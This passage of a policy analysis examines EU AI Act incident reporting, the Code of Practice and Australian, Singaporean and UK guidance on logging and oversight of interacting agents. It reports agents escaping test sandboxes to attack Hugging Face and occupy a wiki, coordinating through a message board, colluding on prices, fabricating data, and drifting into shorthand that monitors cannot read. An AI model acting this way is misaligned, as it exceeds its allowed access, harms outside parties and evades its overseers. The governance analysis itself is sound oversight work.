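The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for systems companies build for particular uses. The strictest model rules apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until 2 August 2026.

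The rules for systems are strictest for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in machinery. Providers must build high-risk systems to record events automatically and to let a person override or stop them. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, explains that deployers must also monitor the system in use and assign someone to oversee it. After a serious incident, the deployer must notify the provider first and then the authorities. The paper proposes notifying both at once, which makes sense for agents that can do a lot of damage while the deployer and provider are communicating.

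These high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, then postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the December 2027 date also applies to a related duty on some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

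The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a defined class of providers will report directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, and the deadlines stay the same. This could help with agents that interact across borders, because one office would hold reports that several national authorities might otherwise have held separately.

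### How the code treats loss of control and collusion

Providers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed its safety and security commitments, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks, including loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources of this risk include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. The definition sets no minimum damage, so it can cover an early warning as well as a disaster. Signatories use it to decide which risks to study before and after release, and an event that meets it is not automatically reportable.

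An appendix to the code lists possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's tendency to collude with other AI models or systems and, as a separate entry, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems. Signatories have committed to consider these tendencies when they identify a model's risks. This gives the code more practical force than the warning India's committee gave four months later about AI systems that collaborate in harmful ways.

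The appendix doesn't define collusion or set a test for it. It also treats collusion as a tendency of a single model, although Vaid's experiments suggest that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on what other agents show it.

### Deadlines and the content of a report

Signatories to the code have between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. The table shows these deadlines alongside those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk systems. The code's deadlines come from the summary in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), and the Article 73 deadlines come from *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies.

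| Kind of harm | General-purpose models, under the code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

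The code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack is a large improvement on California's 15 days. The five days start when a company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it would have had until 25 July, 12 days after Hugging Face ended the attack. An earlier event might have required a report sooner. OpenAI's responders found after the 4 July outage that agents had gained administrator access to the internal software store. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, a report would have been due around 11 July, the day the agents took their first data from Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have argued that a flaw in its own systems, which staff fixed within days, was not serious.

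A report under the code must give the start and end dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events and the model involved. The company must also analyse the root cause, say what it has done or plans to do, recommend any action the AI Office should take and describe related patterns from its monitoring. It must keep the documentation for five years. This is much more than California requires. A truthful account of the events in July would have needed to include the message board. But the code doesn't specifically require the company to report how many agents took part, how to identify each one or whose agents they communicated with. A company could therefore describe 700 cooperating agents as "the model" and leave out how they divided the work.

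Early reports can also be wrong about causes. The outside investigators later rejected OpenAI's first public explanation of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A root cause analysis written in the first five days would probably have contained the same mistake. Signatories must send follow-up reports, where they can correct such errors. But the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out, so nobody else may be able to find the errors. The Act is weaker still for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers must investigate an incident but that no specific rule requires them to report their findings.

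The code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories must draw on near misses when they identify risks, update a model's safety report if near misses call its conclusions into question, and reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. On that reading, OpenAI should have taken the message board into account in June, when its staff saw it, but would not have had to tell the AI Office straight away. The code covers some of the incidents that a harm-based threshold misses, but it mostly leaves the response to the company, where on-call staff had already decided that the test could continue.

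The code lists watching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use as one monitoring method, and Hennis also argues that this method would have caught the agents that took over an old German wiki in the spring. The claim is too strong, because companies may choose among the listed methods, and a developer would have to search a great many forums to notice one abandoned wiki. The developer could much more easily check which websites its own agents had written to.

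### Whether the July attack was a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition and warns that many of its terms are vague or undefined.

The attack clearly did not cause death or serious harm to anyone's health. It almost certainly did not cause "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Even if Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, counted as critical infrastructure, it shut the agents out two days after they began running commands on its servers.

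The next kind of harm is an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. This is harder to dismiss, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the agents stole passwords and keys. But according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems would count only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as discrimination by hiring software. The agents opened very little customer content, so the incident seems to fall far short of that standard. The guidance does not directly govern reports about general-purpose models, but it suggests how the Commission understands the same definition.

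That leaves serious harm to property or the environment, and property fits better. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. Hugging Face still has that code, so OpenAI could argue that copying it did not damage any property. But a company that has to replace stolen logins and check its servers for intruders suffers a loss, and the Act, unlike SB 53, sets no minimum amount. The word "indirectly" also makes it easier to count the cost of cleaning up. A lawyer could defend either answer, but reporting the incident is more sensible.

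The code strengthens the case for reporting, because agents that gain administrator-level access to another company's machines have clearly caused a cybersecurity breach. But a voluntary code cannot add a fifth kind of harm to the Act, so a developer that had not signed the code could still argue that a break-in with no lasting damage was not a serious incident.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. For example, if hundreds of agents found working Hugging Face logins, used a message board to plan an attack and then ran out of computing budget, the Act would probably not require a report, because no one's health, property or rights would have been harmed. Yet a regulator could have learned nearly everything it needed to know from the agents' behavior. The European Commission's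 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting for high-risk systems as an "early warning system". A definition based on harm works badly for that purpose, as it does in SB 53.

Price collusion would be another difficult case. If two shops' agents kept prices high, customers would lose money, but the Act doesn't say whether overpaying counts as harm to property. Each customer might lose very little, and each provider would see only its own agent's prices. A competition authority that noticed the collusion could still investigate under other laws.

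### Models that are not on the market

The main legal objection is that the Act may not have applied to the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* applies this exemption to the July tests, since the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the duties in Article 55 begin only once a model is on the market.

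The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended to test its agents in sandboxes, but they ended up on another company's servers. The wording can be read either way on whether that turned an internal test into a real-world one. If the company's intention decides the matter, the exemption still covers tests in which containment fails, including the most dangerous ones. If the result decides it, a company may learn only afterwards that it had a duty to assess and monitor the model.

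The Commission prefers a broad interpretation. It told Soares that the duties on systemic-risk models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. It also told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption covered models that break out of their tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk advocacy group, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

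Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more doubtful. He told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the sale or supply of a product. An agent that escapes from a test can do harm even if the company has never sold or supplied it.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper from before the attack, sets out one argument that the Act covers a model once its developer builds it into an AI system and deploys that system internally. A model that nobody has built into such a system would stay outside the Act until release. The relevant article doesn't mention putting a general-purpose model "into service", and the paper raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that lawmakers saw no need to cover it. The first argument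 only partly helps the Commission in the July case. OpenAI's research model was certainly running inside an agent, with tools and a computer of its own. But OpenAI was measuring what the agent could do, and using an agent to do the company's work would be a much clearer case of putting it into service.

A simpler reason to think OpenAI had a duty to report is that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of agents on both models. The exemption for work before release is hard to apply to a model the company has already released, so cep leaves out an important fact when it describes "the affected model" as unreleased. OpenAI could reply that the test version had its safeguards switched off and differed from the one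 its customers used, but that is a weaker argument than saying no released model was involved.

Whether a company must report an incident therefore depends partly on which model it happened to use. If OpenAI had given every task to the research model, the agents could have done the same damage, and the company would have had a much better case for not reporting it. Companies usually test their most capable models before release, so the legal doubt is greatest for the models that regulators most need to hear about. Parliament and the member states could remove this doubt by stating that the reporting duty applies whenever a model affects systems outside its developer's control.

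### What OpenAI reported and what it did not

OpenAI did report the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026). The article doesn't give the date of the report, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline. Two other cases, in which agents acted before the July attack, are less clear.

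| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, and then OpenAI | Yes |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers | None by 18 September |

OpenAI's agents occupied the wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported on 7 September that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) may explain the contradiction. It reported Regnier as saying that the Commission had received "an incident report from OpenAI", which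 could have meant the earlier one about Hugging Face.

The difference matters for judging how broadly OpenAI interprets its duty to report. Hennis assumes that the company reported the wiki and finds it hard to see why it had to, since nobody was hurt and nothing important stopped working. He suggests that companies may be more willing to report doubtful cases because, under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI did not report the wiki and told the Commission only about its most serious known incident. Euractiv concluded that the company might be interpreting the duty narrowly.

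Independent security researchers revealed on 11 September that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download software packages. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

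Soares goes further than the evidence in describing this as a failure to submit a report that the Act required. Euractiv's headline makes a similar claim, but its article concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI says RubyGems suffered no harm, and even on the researchers' account, an unsuccessful attempt to exploit a flaw might not qualify. The more important failure may be that the Commission apparently had to rely on outsiders to learn what had happened, so it could not judge the seriousness of the incident for itself.

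The wiki incident shows the same weakness. The Next Web points out that no monitoring by OpenAI or the AI Office caught the takeover, and that there is no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that has no concrete consequence. This is a large gap for agents that coordinate, because a channel between supposedly separate agents is harmless until they use it for something, and after that there may be only hours to act. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster, but a company can change its own framework at any time.

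### The AI Office's requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it required AI developers to provide information about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received requests. The safety questions covered protection against security threats, access for independent testers and monitoring after release. The questions were general, and some of the companies had no known incidents.

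In October, the Commission also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about several cyberattacks by their systems, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. California's attorney general made a similar complaint about what OpenAI sent him. The Commission has an advantage because it can fine a company for supplying incomplete information.

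The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked, according to Uuk's newsletter, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about numbers may be the most useful, because a company that has reported one incident would have to tell the Commission about others it had judged too minor to report. Officials could then see how it had been deciding which incidents to report. The newsletter doesn't mention any question about how agents had communicated or whether agents from different companies had interacted.

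By 6 December neither company faced formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission said it was still assessing their replies and that Bloomberg reported formal investigations could open that month or in January. Officials might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would then be less about whether a particular event was serious enough to report, but officials would still have to overcome the research exemption. A fine could reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

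Sources disagree about what else the Commission could do. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying on 11 September that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Regnier is right, because the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to do any of these things and fine a provider that refuses. Scannell's stronger point is that a restriction may achieve little if people can still reach the model online.

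A recall would have achieved even less in July, because the research model was not on sale. The useful order would have been to stop the test. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised a related problem with Soares, which is that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. He suggests that regulators spell out which safety measures they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem. For agents that coordinate, such measures would be more useful than a recall, since a new model could find the old message board and continue coordinating.

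### Logs of exchanges between different companies' agents

The Act does not require anyone to keep a complete record of messages between agents from different providers. The logging rule in Article 12 covers only high-risk systems, which would exclude most of the agents that have caused trouble so far, including OpenAI's hacking agents and the pricing agents in the economists' experiments. Article 55 requires developers of the largest models to document serious incidents, but not to keep a continuous log that might reveal one.

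Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system performs. The Act specifies minimum log entries only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide which events are relevant.

Suppose that from 2028 a bank uses an agent to decide on loans, which is a high-risk use, and this agent asks a data company's agent about an applicant's income. Suppose also that the data company's agent, which only supplies information, is not itself high-risk. A careful provider of the bank's agent would have it log the question and the answer, because a wrong answer could lead to an unfair refusal. The bank would then have to keep that log for at least six months. But the Act would not oblige the data company to log how its agent reached the answer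 or which other agents it asked. An investigator could see that the bank received a false figure but be unable to find out where it came from.

Even if both agents were high-risk, it might not be possible to match the entries in their logs. The Act doesn't require the companies to give each agent an identity that the other can recognise, to synchronise their clocks or to record whether a person had authorised the exchange. It also doesn't require them to log notes that agents leave in shared files, unless the provider considers these relevant events. OpenAI's agents first made contact through a software store, so a log of direct messages would not have recorded it.

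The duty to report works the same way. If the bank noticed that the exchange had led to a serious incident, it would notify the provider of its own agent and then the authorities. Neither step involves the provider of the data company's agent, who may be the only one able to correct the fault. Investigators could ask that provider for its records, but it might have deleted them by then. The technical standards that will support the high-risk rules could require logs to identify the other agent in each exchange and use a common time format. The delay until December 2027 leaves some time to add these requirements, but they would not cover the far larger number of agents that the Act does not class as high-risk.

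## Australian, Singaporean and British guidance for organisations that deploy agents

Few of the reporting and logging rules in California and the EU apply to a hotel chain or wholesaler that uses agents, because it isn't a frontier developer and most of its agents won't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Public bodies in Australia, Singapore and the UK issued non-binding guidance for such organisations in 2026. The guidance is more detailed than those laws on what a company should record, when a person should approve an agent's action, and what to do when the company's agent deals with someone else's.

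The Australian document is the most thorough on dealings between companies. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which has not committed to acting on it. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few organisations yet deliberately connect their agents to one another. Walmart, for example, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Much of the guidance therefore concerns arrangements that are only starting to appear, and much of its evidence comes from simulations.

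### How far one company's control reaches

Reid and colleagues' framework has three tiers: "singular governance" (one organisation runs every agent), "federated governance" (several organisations accept shared rules, such as a marketplace's terms of use) and "open environments" (no common rules apply). A company should identify its tier first, then choose controls and work out which problems it can't fix alone.

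An organisation can easily pick the wrong tier. For example, a shop that builds a service agent for human customers may believe that it governs every agent involved. If a customer then uses a personal AI assistant to argue for a refund, the shop's agent is dealing with an agent that the shop doesn't control and never tested against.

Within each tier, Reid and colleagues separate the failure from the conditions that make it likely. They list controls that could prevent the failure, limit the damage or supply the records that other controls need. They leave the choice of controls to each company, since one that suits a payments system may be too expensive for a meeting scheduler. This is sensible advice for managers, but it doesn't set a requirement that auditors can check.

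An earlier report by the same institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, covered only agents inside one organisation. It named six failure modes:

- cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's error spreads through the others;
- communication failures, in which agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles;
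- monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input;
- conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes when they should be checking them;
- deficient theory of mind, in which an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or wants;
- mixed motives, in which each agent sensibly pursues its own goal and the group does badly.

In 2026 the researchers reclassified monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives as conditions that lead to failures. This is useful because a company can check before launch whether all its agents run on the same model.

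### Familiar management problems and new ones

Many of these failures resemble ones that offices have managed for decades. Reid and colleagues list familiar remedies, such as giving each worker only the permissions the job needs, preventing anyone from both requesting and approving a payment, keeping an audit trail and vetting suppliers. For such problems, a company mostly has to extend its existing rules to agents.

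In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request in plain text, without specifying a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with compulsory fields would have blocked the booking until the chatbot asked for the missing details. Such misunderstandings are common. Reid and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues, who attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents.

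Companies also know the problem of people following orders from someone with no authority to give them, and it can arise between agents. An agent that isn't allowed to make payments can request one from a payments agent, which may comply because language models tend to treat the instructions they receive as legitimate. The remedy is to check authority against the company's own records before each sensitive action, and never to accept another agent's message as proof of it. In July, one of OpenAI's agents wrongly treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation.

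Other problems are new because agents differ from employees. Agents can pass on an error faster than a supervisor can react, so Reid and colleagues want companies to rely more on automatic limits. A company may also start hundreds of agents from one specification, and any flaw in it then appears in all of them. Using different models gives only limited protection. Kim and colleagues, in research the Australian report cites, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

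In mid-2025, an error became entrenched in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

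Reid and colleagues suggest labelling every shared file with its author and the evidence behind it, which would have shown that the Claude agent had created this one itself. They also recommend mixing models from different companies, but concede that AI Village already did so and the error spread anyway.

Agents' identities are short-lived too. A company may start an agent for one task and shut it down minutes later, so the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit can't deter it. If a lead agent stops, the helper agents it started may keep running unless they are shut down too. Agents are also easy to create in large numbers. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. If a thousand agents recommend a seller, they may therefore belong to a dozen people or even just one.

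The hardest new problem may be messages that people can't read. People could have read most of the agents' messages in the July attack, but Reid and colleagues expect that agents could drift into shorthand because it is efficient, without intending to hide anything. They note that the documentation for Claude Fable 5 discusses the model's tendency to write reasoning people can't follow. A company can require a readable summary with each message, but the summary may not match the agent's real reasoning. It can also have another program paraphrase every message, which blocks many hidden signals but not all.

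### Failures between companies

The federated tier most closely matches the coordination that India's committee worried about, because no single company can see or stop all the agents. Reid and colleagues identify 12 failures that become important in this tier. The table lists one or two of the controls they pair with each failure.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
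| Miscommunication | Two companies' agents use the same word differently | An agreed vocabulary | The companies jointly |
| Infection | Malicious instructions spread through messages | Filters, and labels showing where each item came from | Each company and the platform |
| Deceptive bargaining | An agent lies to win a deal | Human approval of irreversible deals, and records of past conduct | Each company and the platform |
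| Overuse of a shared resource | Every agent takes what it needs and the supply runs out | Quotas | The platform |
| Collusion | Pricing agents settle on high prices | Monitoring of prices across all sellers | The platform |
| Escape from agreed channels | An agent follows a link to an outside system | A list of permitted connections | Each company |
| Destabilising reactions | Many agents respond to one signal at the same moment | Delays and circuit breakers | The platform |
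| Broken attribution | Nobody can join the companies' logs | Shared identities and a tamper-evident log | The platform |
| Unsanctioned deals | An agent commits its company without authority | Confirmation of terms, and a cooling-off period | Each company and the platform |
| Breach of data duties | Protected data crosses to another company | Placeholders that stand in for real data | Each company |
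| Monitoring gap | No company can see the overall pattern | Pooled monitoring and incident reports | The companies jointly |
| Testing gap | No company can test the whole system | A shared test environment | The companies jointly |

The report lists nothing that a company can do by itself about four of the 12: overuse, destabilising reactions, broken attribution and the monitoring gap. All four need rules or infrastructure that cover everyone. This is a strong argument against relying on each company's internal policy, but it leaves open who would pay for the shared infrastructure and run it. A marketplace is an obvious candidate, but one that earns a percentage of each sale may have little reason to look for high prices.

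Because companies can profit when their agents collude, Reid and colleagues want the shared rules to require monitoring for collusion. In their example, a marketplace detects prices rising together and automatically suspends the agents involved. That would work as a circuit breaker, but prices also rise together when a common supplier charges everyone more. The marketplace would therefore need cost data, or a quick way for honest sellers to appeal.

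A company can do little about the agents it meets in open environments. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat all such agents as untrusted and to limit what their own agents can do, because the public registries that might identify unknown agents are mostly not in place.

### Singapore's framework

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, gives more practical advice on running agents inside a company in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The current version of the framework dates from May, with an update in June, and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

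IMDA treats logging as a core part of an agent, alongside the model and its tools. The log should record the agent's actions, decisions and interactions across all its components, including its instructions, memory, planning, tools and the protocols it uses to reach other agents. Logging every component helps identify the cause of a mistake. If an agent orders the wrong part, the tool log shows the order, but only logs of the other components can show whether the agent planned badly, retrieved an old part number from memory or received a misleading message.

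IMDA comes close to defining a "critical decision point", a term that India's committee left undefined. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as payments or permanent deletions) or unusual. One of its examples is a delivery route twice as long as the median, which an engineer could easily turn into an alert threshold. Users could add their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a set price. However, these triggers apply to one agent at a time, so a hundred agents could each place an ordinary order without triggering any of them.

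IMDA also says the system should enforce approvals where possible. An agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask first, but a payment tool that won't run without a manager's sign-off is much harder to get around.

Because no company can foresee everything its agents will do, IMDA recommends rolling them out gradually and monitoring them continuously. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos decided where to start by scoring each type of IT request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Agents now handle about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on their own, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and agents don't touch the riskiest 10%. Dayos says it will reconsider that group as safeguards improve. It reports saving $121,000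 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so the case shows that the arrangement is practical but not how safe it is.

IMDA is more specific about identity than the Indian guidelines. It recommends that each agent have its own identity that others can verify cryptographically, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The company should record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user, and should not let users give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

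IMDA tells companies that use an outside supplier's agents to ask for logs of tool calls and access history, and to choose another product or restrict the agents' access if the supplier can't provide them. A large bank could insist on the logs, but a small shop probably couldn't. The drug company MSD takes the simpler approach of confining each supplier's agents to that supplier's own software by default. This prevents many failures between agents by keeping them from interacting, but it also rules out whatever they might have achieved together.

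### The British regulators' paper

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a discussion paper, not a statement of policy. The paper's main contribution is to explain which existing laws apply to agents. In its example, a retailer's assistant that recommends products, offers store credit, arranges refunds and communicates with a pricing agent could interest all four regulators at once.

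The clearest demand for an audit trail comes from data protection. The paper's summary states that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, requires traceable logs. The fuller discussion is more cautious: companies need logs because they have duties to keep records and capture the reasons for decisions. Companies should be able to give the people affected an explanation, and anyone who reviews a significant decision must be genuinely able to change it. But these duties concern personal data. Two agents negotiating the price of steel may exchange almost none, so data protection law would barely apply to their logs.

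The regulators want companies to set clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person before going ahead. They also explain that the timing of a checkpoint matters because a shopping agent can compare products, accept terms, pay and share the customer's data almost simultaneously, while a person would make each decision separately. A checkpoint is useful only after the agent has compared products, when the customer has something to judge, and before it pays.

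The DRCF holds that a company remains responsible for obeying the law however independently its agents act. This doesn't settle which company is at fault when several are involved, and the regulators accept that opaque systems and cascading errors make fault harder to establish. They suggest mapping the systems involved and perhaps using "transparency agents" to help. According to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), companies have asked for coordination among regulators and for rules tied to how much autonomy an agent has.

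The paper's warning about pricing collusion rests on simulations. The regulators describe the risk that agents might develop hidden ways to communicate as more speculative. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) first presents the findings as "real behaviours" in models already in commercial use, and then explains that they came from simulated conditions. A reader who stops before that explanation might think regulators had found agents fixing prices outside simulations.

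The DRCF recognises that harm can arise across a network even when each agent seems harmless, but in its summary it only advises businesses to be "mindful" of collusion. The Australian proposal to monitor all sellers in a marketplace is much closer to something a regulator could require.

### An order that passes through four agents

An invented example shows what an audit trail between companies would need. A hotel wants 200 bath towels at $5 each. Its stock agent asks its purchasing agent to buy them, and the purchasing agent sends the order to a wholesaler's sales agent. The wholesaler sells towels in cases of 20. Its sales agent takes "200" to mean cases and asks a delivery company's booking agent for transport. The next morning 4,000 towels arrive with a bill for $20,000.

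Joined together, the three companies' logs might contain these entries, all with the same trace number.

| Time | Agent | Authority | Message | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Hotel's stock agent, copy 14 | Housekeeping manager: may request goods but not buy them | Asks the purchasing agent for 200 bath towels | Reads the stock count |
| 09:00:05 | Hotel's purchasing agent, copy 3 | Purchasing manager: up to $2,000 an order | Orders quantity 200 from the wholesaler | Looks up the price of one towel |
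| 09:00:09 | Wholesaler's sales agent, copy 881 | Head of sales: may accept any order in stock | Accepts quantity 200, then asks for delivery of 200 cases | Enters an order for 200 cases |
| 09:00:14 | Delivery company's booking agent, copy 52 | Depot manager: may book any free vehicle | Asks the wholesaler to confirm, since this customer usually needs only a van | Checks past deliveries |
| 09:00:16 | Wholesaler's sales agent, copy 881 | As before | Confirms | None |
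| 09:00:17 | Delivery company's booking agent, copy 52 | As before | Accepts the job | Books a lorry |

Everything happened in 15 seconds, and each agent acted within the authority its company had given it. An investigator can use each column to answer a different question, and the trace number links the rows.

- **Agent identity** must point to the particular running copy. If the wholesaler runs a thousand copies of its sales agent, the model's name alone doesn't show which one took the order. Reid and colleagues ask for this level of detail, and for a named person responsible for each agent.
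- **Authority** should include the limit, who set it and when the agent last checked it. In an example from the Australian report, a manager halves a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one.
- **The message** should appear as the agent sent it, along with what the receiving agent took it to mean. In the towel order both companies' logs would show "200", so the messages alone would look consistent.
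- **The tool call** shows what an agent did, which may differ from what it told others. The wholesaler's agent told the hotel it had accepted "200" but entered 200 cases in its own order system.
- **The time** is useful only if the companies' clocks agree. If the wholesaler's clock were ten seconds slow, its agent would seem to have confirmed the delivery before anyone asked.
- **The shared trace number** travels with the order from company to company. Programmers already use such numbers to follow a request through a large website. Without one, an investigator would have to match entries by time and content, which could be hopeless at a wholesaler that takes hundreds of orders a minute.

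The full record makes the cause fairly clear. The hotel's purchasing agent dropped the word "towels", the wholesaler's agent guessed the unit, and the delivery company's agent noticed something odd but asked the agent that had made the mistake.

### When one company's log is missing

Every message between companies should appear in both the sender's log and the receiver's, so each log can be checked against the other. If the delivery company kept no log, the wholesaler's log would still show the wrong unit. It should also show the question about the lorry, but the wholesaler could delete that entry and claim nobody had warned it, and no other record would contradict the claim.

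If the hotel kept no log, the wholesaler's log would still show that an order for "200" had arrived, but nobody could prove that the stock agent had asked for single towels or that the purchasing agent had a $2,000 limit. The hotel would lack its best evidence in a dispute over the bill, which is a good reason to keep a log even if no law requires one.

Losing the wholesaler's log would damage the investigation most. The hotel and the delivery company never contacted each other, so only the shared trace number would connect their records. An investigator could see that 200 towels had become 200 cases somewhere in between, but not whether the sales agent misread the order, an employee changed it, or malicious instructions reached the agent from elsewhere. Each cause needs a different repair, and the wholesaler, which is best placed to identify the cause, also has the most to lose if it is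 found.

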